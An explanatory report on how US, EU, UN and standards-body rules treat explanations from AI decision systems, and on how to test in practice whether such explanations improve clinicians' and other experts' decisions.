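In the US, whether clinical decision support software needs FDA review can depend on how well it explains its recommendations. This software helps health professionals with diagnosis, treatment or prevention. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of it from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

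*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated January 29, is the FDA's current guidance on these conditions. A version issued earlier that month had replaced guidance from 2022. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, how it works, what data it was built on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data, and that the most important information come first to avoid overloading the reader.

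Software might suggest treatments for high blood pressure by matching a patient's record to a published guideline. A doctor can open the guideline and check the match. The FDA also lists machine learning among the approaches a developer might describe, but a doctor can't check that the same way. If she reads that a network learned from 80,000 patients at nine hospitals, she can judge whether her patient resembles them, but she can't repeat the network's calculation.

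Under the guidance, developers may need to test only "in some cases" whether their software meets this condition. The law depends on what the software is intended to do, not on how doctors use it. This is a weakness, because the FDA cites automation bias as a reason for its approach, and the experiments with clinicians give little reason to think explanations prevent automation bias. In the JAMA study, heatmaps did not clearly reduce the harm from biased models.

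Two limits make the exemption less dangerous. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify, so the models in the JAMA study would have needed FDA review however good their explanations were. Software for urgent decisions can't qualify either, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA would still oversee a program that uses near real-time measurements to predict deaths in the hospital and prompt immediate care.

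The FDA also has limited freedom to ask for more, because Congress wrote the condition. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, reports that critics of the 2022 version included the current chairman of the Senate health committee. They argued that the FDA's conditions went beyond the law and held back innovation.

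### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing too low, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires for automated decisions.

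The EU's highest court ruled on the dispute over what counts as meaningful on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loan applicants.

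datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, by which the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" makes this a demand for faithfulness as well as clarity. Suppose a credit model uses income but not postal code, and people in some areas tend to earn less. Some versions of SHAP would give the postal code part of the blame for a low score, just as one version gave credit to the unused shipping address in the fraud example. A customer who was told that her postal code had lowered her score would have a false idea of the procedure, and moving house wouldn't help her.

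However, the ruling doesn't require companies to test whether their explanations are faithful or whether customers understand them. The customer has to suspect a problem and complain. If the company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure. The procedure lets someone independent examine the model, but only once there is a dispute.

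The right covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would not usually apply to a diagnosis by a doctor who consulted an AI.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles deal with explanations:

- **Article 13** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the organizations using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must include information that helps explain the output.
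- **Article 14** requires the provider to make human oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must clearly explain the role of the AI and the main elements of the decision.

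A rejected job applicant could use Article 86 even if a manager made the final choice, but it is less clear how much she would learn. An employer might reply that the AI ranked her 40th and the manager interviewed the top ten. That reply describes the AI's role but doesn't explain the ranking, and courts have yet to settle whether it is enough. Patients will rarely benefit from the article because it applies to a list of uses such as employment, credit and policing, not to medical devices in general.

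None of the three articles requires evidence that an explanation improves decisions. Article 14 comes closest because it requires effective oversight, which an explanation arguably doesn't provide if it leaves people unable to notice errors.

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products.

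The date for Article 86 is harder to determine. It is in a different chapter and was also due to apply from August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendment postpones the provisions that define the legal framework for these systems. A company could therefore argue that people have no right to these explanations until December 2027.

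How the articles apply in practice will depend heavily on harmonised standards, which translate them into technical requirements. A provider that follows a standard can presume that its system complies with the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, one of the main reasons for the postponement. The standards could require providers to test explanations with users, or a well-written manual could be enough.

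### Automated driving

The AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle-approval rules. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The transport organization ERTICO expected them to enter into force in late July.

The main document a manufacturer must produce is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After launch, it must monitor the vehicles and report on them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the draft set no single performance score that every vehicle must reach.

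So the manufacturer has to explain to the authorities why the car is safe, not why the car made a particular turn. A safety case could rest on millions of simulated kilometers without explaining any single decision. If the manufacturer does cite an explanation as evidence, such as a heatmap that seems to show the car responding to pedestrians, the authorities would have good reason to ask for a test in which the manufacturer erases the pedestrian from the scene and checks whether the car still brakes.

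The rules also cover recorded data, and delegates amended the data specifications while finalizing the text, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, for example, requires the car to log events such as the system switching on, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency maneuver. Investigators can tell from such a log whether the system was driving when the car crashed, but not why it planned the path it did. To rerun the scene with one object removed, they would also need the sensor data and the exact software version.

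### Banks and their supervisors

Banking supervisors want to understand the models that banks use to approve loans and calculate how much capital they need. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine whether this is possible with complex AI. They work with the Financial Stability Institute, a body in Basel that supports financial supervisors, but the paper gives only their own views and creates no rules.

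Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that many existing guidelines don't mention explainability. General requirements to document, validate and monitor models imply it, but banks may be unable to meet these requirements for a large neural network. Explanation methods help only partly, because their results can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors might accept a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank controls the risks in other ways. For capital calculations, a supervisor could allow such models only for certain kinds of lending, or limit how far they can reduce the required capital.

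Some national authorities already ask for more. Switzerland's financial regulator made explainability one of its key points for banks in December 2024, according to CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary.

### A standard that permits justifications

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254). It catalogs explanation methods to help companies choose one that meets their legal duties, and includes guidance on evaluating explanations. It is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

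A company could follow the ISO/IEC catalog's definition of an explanation and still break data protection law. A late draft distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected a decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient reason for the decision whether or not that reason affected it. An explanation can express either one. If a model diagnosed pneumonia because it detected a portable scanner, and the software justified the diagnosis by pointing to a shadow on the lung, that would still count as an explanation. A similar justification for a credit score seems unlikely to satisfy the EU Court, which asks for the procedure "actually applied".

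The draft also has an annex on the risks of explanations, including confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A justification that had no effect on the decision could easily contribute to all three.

### Who has to prove a benefit

| Text | Who explains what to whom | Status in December 2026 | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency principles for medical devices | Manufacturers tell users and patients about the device, and its logic if available | Voluntary | None |
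| FDA draft on AI devices | Manufacturers tell the FDA and users how the device works and what its output means | Draft, not binding | That users understand the device, and often that it helps them |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Developers tell health professionals the basis for a recommendation | Final, not binding | Usability tests in some cases |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Companies tell people how an automated decision used their data | In force | None in advance |
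| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers tell organizations how to interpret and oversee a system | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | None specific to explanations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations tell affected people the AI's role in a decision | Start date open to argument | None |
| UN rules on automated driving | Manufacturers tell authorities why a vehicle is safe | Adopted June 2026 | That the vehicle is safe |
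| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Nobody has to explain anything | Published, voluntary | None |

The FDA draft is the only text here in which a regulator asks for evidence about people's decisions, but that evidence concerns the device as a whole.

One defense of testing the product as a whole is that patients and passengers care about the result. If doctors diagnose more accurately with a device, it may not matter which part of the device caused the improvement. This is a reasonable basis for authorizing a product, but not for advertising its explanations as a safety feature. It also doesn't justify exempting software from review just because it explains itself, since the regulator may then never see a test of the whole product.

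### Why regulators leave the method open

None of these texts requires a particular explanation method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. One reason is that products differ, and a radiologist, a patient and an engineer may each need a different account of the same output. The FDA and its partners say that the right information depends on a device's risks and its users' needs. The FDA also lets developers of decision support choose another approach if it meets the condition in the law. ISO and IEC likewise say that the right way to explain a system depends on the context and the people involved.

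Another reason for flexibility is that the methods are immature. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite their inaccuracy and instability, and the controlled tests support this view. If a 2018 law had required saliency maps, hospitals might have bought tools that used Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when researchers randomized the network. Flexibility also helps with products that must work in widely varying conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative at the UN forum explained in March 2026 that the driving rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A fixed list of road scenes could never include everything a car will meet, and manufacturers could tune their systems to pass it.

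These are good reasons not to prescribe a method, but they don't justify leaving the result untested. The FDA's approach to imaging devices shows that a regulator can let companies design a product as they like and still ask whether doctors do better with it. Cost is a better argument against testing every explanation, because tests take up experts' time and a small company might drop the explanation rather than pay for a test. A regulator could limit the expense by requiring a test only when a company claims that the explanation makes the product safer or uses it to qualify for lighter oversight.

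## What a test in the domain of use should contain

A company that claims its explanations help people make better decisions needs a test that could prove the claim wrong. Researchers have published useful requirements and checklists for such tests, but a team can meet most of the items without measuring people's decisions.

### Four requirements

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the more realistic of the fraud experiments, list four requirements for showing that an explanation is useful in practice: a real task, real data, real users, and a design that isolates the explanation's incremental effect.

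A real task has its own measure of success. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) give the example of finding homes with lead hazards. Suppose 5% of homes have a hazard, 30% of the homes that a model flags have one, and inspectors can visit 300 homes a month. They would find about 15 hazards by choosing homes at random and 90 by following the model. Explanations are useful if they help inspectors skip some of the 210 false alarms and find more than 90 hazards. The model's accuracy over the whole city matters much less, because inspectors will never visit most of the homes.

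Real data are messier than benchmark data. A public agency may combine jail bookings, ambulance calls and mental health records, and count each over several periods, producing a very large number of overlapping features. The records also have an order in time, so researchers who split them at random may train the model on events that happened after the ones it has to predict. The model will then seem more accurate than it will be in use.

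Real users are people who already do the job. They know enough to question an explanation, and the new system has to beat their usual performance.

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers must compare it with the model's output alone, using enough cases to detect a difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize an experiment in which five anesthesiologists tried to identify patients at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with no model. But the experiment had no arm in which they saw only the model's risk score, so it provides no evidence about the effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues included such an arm in their own fraud experiment, but it had just three analysts and so only partly met the requirement.

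### Two checklists

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist of five questions for papers on explanation methods:

1. Does the paper define precisely what the explanation should achieve, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment prove the main claim wrong?
3. Do the researchers test faithfulness in a way that suits the purpose, instead of relying on a convincing picture?
4. Does the paper describe a concrete use, and not just a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
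5. Have the researchers tested the explanation with people in the intended setting?

They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five, but cite earlier work that meets each one individually. The second question is the most useful because it requires a team to be specific. A study could disprove "doctors who see the heatmap reject more of the model's wrong diagnoses", but it is hard to say what would disprove "the heatmap supports transparency". The fifth question has a gap because a study comparing a model plus explanations with no model at all would satisfy it.

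For clinical tools, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLIX-M, a checklist of 14 items in four categories.

| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for |
| Clinical attributes | Relevance to the task, agreement with clinical reasoning, whether a clinician can act on it |
| Decision attributes | Correctness, confidence, consistency, robustness, causal validity |
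| Model attributes | Fit with the patient's history, bias and fairness, troubleshooting, interpretation of the findings, limitations |

Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes on four-point scales, for example from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant". Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional and plan to refine it with a wider group of experts.

The checklist's 14 items don't include a study arm with the model's output alone or a minimum number of clinicians. The checklist also favors plausibility. For medical images, Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring correctness by how often the heatmap hits the region experts expect, which doesn't test whether the model used that region.

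They also recommend that dashboards display only variables that are highly relevant and that clinicians can act on. A long hospital stay, for example, predicts that a patient will get worse, but a doctor can't do anything about it, so it would appear only as optional background. This keeps the display short, but it could hide the fact that a risk score depends mostly on the length of stay or the type of scanner, which a doctor would want to know.

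### Twelve items out of fourteen

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 of the 14 CLIX-M items as fully addressed. The paper's system helps doctors tell apart rare nerve and muscle diseases that look alike. It retrieves facts from a database built from medical papers and guidelines, and the language model GPT-4.1 writes a comparison with citations. All 203 papers the system cited were in the right field, compared with at most 15.3% of those cited by general-purpose models told to cite papers.

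The evidence from clinicians is much more limited. Three neurologists from one hospital, all co-authors of the paper, rated the texts. One was a first-year trainee. Another had refined 22 of the 36 patient scenarios and rated only 11 texts. The researchers expect the system to be most useful to general practitioners, who rarely see these diseases, but no general practitioners took part.

The neurologists gave ratings from 1 to 5 without being told which system had written each text. They could probably guess, because almost all the identifiers of medical papers appeared in the new system's texts. All three rated those texts easier to verify, as one would expect of texts with citations. None of them made a diagnosis in the study, so it can't show whether the citations prevent mistakes.

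Several of the 12 items rest on weak evidence:

- **Agreement with clinical reasoning:** Ahmed and colleagues cite the two senior neurologists' agreement on how verifiable the texts were. On whether a general practitioner could safely follow a text without a specialist, the same two neurologists' ratings had a correlation of about zero (−0.09).
- **Consistency:** Brankovic and colleagues want to know how much explanations change when developers vary the method or the model. Ahmed and colleagues cite a setting that makes the language model's answers more repeatable, along with agreement among AI judges and between neurologists. Judges can agree about a text even if a small change to the system would have produced a different one.
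- **Correctness:** The paper's abstract reports 99% "claim-support agreement". In the audit behind this figure, GPT-4.1, the same model that wrote the texts, compared 200 claims with the abstracts cited for them. It found that 53% of the claims followed from the abstract and 1% contradicted it. The other 46% did neither, but they count toward the 99%.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small and drawn from one institution. A reader who sees only "12 of 14" would not learn this, so reviewers should look at the evidence behind each item.

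### A test in four stages

A safer approach is to test in stages, starting with the cheapest, and to decide in advance which results would end a claim.

**Automatic checks** come first and serve only as a filter, so an explanation with a good deletion score still has to go through the later stages. The team can randomize the model's weights and see whether the explanation changes, or change the inputs that the explanation presents as decisive and see whether the model's output changes. If there is little change in either test, the team should stop claiming that the explanation shows what the model relies on. Brankovic and colleagues also recommend training the model several times and comparing the explanations. If the top factors differ from one copy to the next, the explanations may still describe each copy correctly, but the team can't claim that they identify the most important signs of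 a disease.

The test should include **planted errors in domain data**. For example, a team could train one copy of a model on a hospital's own X-rays with a planted shortcut, and another copy without it. People who would inspect the real system then examine both copies without being told about the shortcut. Some of them see explanations and others don't. If explanations don't help them reject the faulty copy, or make them reject the sound copy just as often, the team should stop claiming that the explanations reveal errors.

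Researchers can test systems that write text by planting errors in the evidence. Ahmed and colleagues added 15 false statements. The model resisted 12, hedged on one and repeated two. One of those two was that corticosteroids harm patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for whom they are standard treatment. The paper counts all 15 errors as detectable because a clinician could follow the citations, but it doesn't report asking any clinicians to try, which would have been the more important test.

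**An expert study** measures the effect of adding an explanation to the output. Researchers randomly assign experts to see the output alone or with its explanation, and ideally assign a third group to see it with a random explanation. The cases should include some in which the output is wrong. The team should decide beforehand on the smallest benefit worth having, such as two percentage points. If the whole confidence interval is below that, the claim of a useful benefit has failed. If the interval includes both zero and two points, the benefit remains unproven and the company shouldn't advertise it. If experts clearly agree with wrong outputs more often when they see the explanation, the company shouldn't claim that the explanation is a safeguard, even if average accuracy improves.

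**Monitoring in use** is necessary because staff get used to a tool, patients change and developers update models. A hospital could hide the explanation in a random tenth of cases and compare doctors' decisions with diagnoses confirmed later. It should withdraw the explanation if doctors follow wrong outputs more often when they see it, and withdraw the claim of a benefit if the improvement from the expert study doesn't appear. This comparison works only where someone eventually learns the right answer, which is often not the case in bail or lending decisions.

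### How many clinicians

Suppose clinicians are right 73% of the time with the output alone, close to the 72.3% in the first melanoma study, and the team wants to detect a rise to 78%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power). The number of independent readings needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

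where p₁ is 0.73, p₂ is 0.78, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the 5% level and 80% power. The result is about 1,160.

Readings by the same clinician aren't independent, because a skilled clinician tends to be right more often on every case. The design effect corrects for this. With m cases per clinician and a correlation of ρ between one clinician's readings,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

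If each clinician reads 20 cases and the correlation between readings by the same clinician is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs 1,160 × 1.95, or about 2,260 readings, which takes about 113 clinicians. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. At 0.10, each arm would need about 168 clinicians.

Smaller benefits require far larger studies:

| Rise from 73% to | Independent readings per arm | Clinicians per arm, 20 cases each |
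|---|---|---|
| 78% | 1,160 | 113 |
| 75.5% | 4,800 | 468 |
| 74.5% | 13,500 | 1,317 |

The last row shows a gain of 1.5 points, about what heatmaps seemed to add to the standard model in the JAMA study. Giving each clinician more cases only slightly reduces the number of clinicians needed. With 40 cases each, the test in the first row would still need 86 clinicians per arm, and it would need at least 58 however many cases each clinician was given.

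A better way to save effort is to have every clinician read some cases with explanations and others without, in random order. Differences in skill between clinicians then largely cancel out. If explanations help all clinicians about equally, roughly 55 clinicians, each reading 20 cases in each condition, could replace the 226 in the two separate arms. However, seeing explanations may change how clinicians read the cases without them.

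The calculation also assumes many different patients. If all the clinicians read the same 20 cases, the result may not hold for other patients, even if many clinicians take part.

The sample size needed to study responses to wrong outputs should be calculated separately. If the AI is right 85% of the time, only three of a clinician's 20 cases will have wrong outputs. Detecting a rise in agreement with wrong outputs from 63% to 68%, about the size seen in the first melanoma study, would then take around 520 clinicians per arm. If half the outputs were wrong, it would take about 205. But clinicians who see that many errors may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work. Researchers who add errors should therefore report results for right and wrong outputs separately, then weight them by the error rate expected in practice.

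### Matching the evidence to the claim

Many claims don't need such a large study. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2020) distinguish five uses of explanations in public policy, each with its own users. The table gives suggested evidence for each use.

| Claim | Users | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| It helps find faults in a model | Developers | They find more planted faults, or find them faster, than with ordinary tests |
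| It helps decide whether to adopt a model | Managers and regulators | They become better at accepting sound models and rejecting flawed ones |
| It shows when to override an output | Doctors, inspectors, social workers | All four stages, including an arm with the output alone |
| It helps choose what to do | Doctors, inspectors, social workers | They choose better actions, and ideally the results improve |
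| It helps people contest or change a decision | Applicants, patients | Rerunning the model confirms the stated reasons, and people find more planted errors in their records |

A developer who is debugging a model can often test a suspicion directly. For example, some US police departments use models to predict which officers are at risk of misconduct. If an explanation ranks the status of an investigation highly, the model may be using a finding made long after the incident. The developer can remove that field, retrain the model and measure the effect, without a study of police managers.

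Choosing an action is harder because these explanations don't show causes. If an officer's high risk score seems to come from stressful assignments, a manager might move the officer to calmer work. That would help if stress causes the misconduct, but not if the department sends its most aggressive officers to stressful calls.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 researchers and 32 online workers with investments to rate how important 12 properties of explanations are for different uses. Faithfulness scored highest for auditing a model, at 4.66 out of 5. Communicating the AI's uncertainty scored highest for supporting a decision, at 4.31, while faithfulness scored 4.22. Completeness, meaning how much of the model's reasoning the explanation covers, scored 4.28 for auditing but 3.34 for decisions.

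Drawing on their survey, Liao and colleagues propose a useful test for decision support: checking whether people can tell from an explanation when a prediction is uncertain. This is cheaper than a full expert study and closer to the real task than predicting the model's output. They also suggest using the survey's ratings as weights to calculate how well an explanation method suits each use. That relies too heavily on a small survey of opinions, as they partly acknowledge. The fraud analysts' opinions of explanations also did not match how well they performed with them.

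*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) similarly proposes minimum criteria that depend on the needs and risks of each clinical situation.

### Testing the model's results instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that thorough validation of a model's results would protect patients better than current explanation methods, and that regulators shouldn't require explanations. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that requiring explanations of black-box models currently means relying on post-hoc methods. The review *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize.

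This is a good argument against requiring explanations for diagnosis, and the experiments with clinicians mostly support it. But if a company chooses to display an explanation, that explanation still needs to be tested. Suppose validation at several hospitals shows that a model is right 85% of the time. Adding a heatmap doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it might change how often doctors accept its wrong answers, so validation has to cover what doctors do with the whole display.

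Good average results don't help someone who wants to contest a decision. A lender's model may be right about 95% of applicants, but a rejected applicant still needs to know whether it used the wrong income for her.

### Using readable models instead

Rudin, who favors readable models, warns that explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always aiming for a readable model that is as accurate as the black box, and says that most people don't try. One example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with another company's proprietary model, whose reasoning the public could not inspect.

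For data in tables, a team can easily follow this advice by training a scorecard and a black box on the same records and comparing their accuracy on new ones. If they are about equally accurate, the scorecard is the better choice because its rules are the explanation, so nobody has to test whether a separate explanation method is faithful. If the scorecard is slightly less accurate, doctors might still make better decisions with it because they catch more of its mistakes. Researchers can test this by adding the scorecard to the expert study as another arm.

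A readable model still needs a study in its domain of use. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system, but its simplicity didn't make the judges who used it any more interested in explanations of what would have changed its recommendation. People can also overlook a shortcut even when it is visible in the model. The advice to use readable models doesn't yet help with large language models.

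### Settling for cheaper evidence

Expert studies are slow, and developers may replace a model before a study of it ends. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss the related view that developing new methods quickly helps practitioners sooner than careful work on foundations does. Supporters can point to deep learning, where useful methods came long before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could measure their progress by the increasing accuracy of predictions, whereas explanation research has no such clear signal.

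They do think automatic scores can be useful if researchers have first checked them against people's performance on a particular task. A developer could then use such a score to screen later versions. Deletion scores failed this check in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, but a score designed for one task might pass.

The delay is also smaller than it may seem. The JAMA study enrolled 457 clinicians online in less than ten months, about twice as many as the first row of the sample-size table requires for both arms. A developer who updates a model can repeat the automatic checks and the planted-error tests within days, and needs a new expert study only if the display, intended use or model accuracy has changed substantially. Until a study is finished, the developer can release the explanation with a narrower claim. If the automatic checks support it, the developer can say that the display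 shows which factors influenced the output, without promising that it will help doctors catch mistakes.
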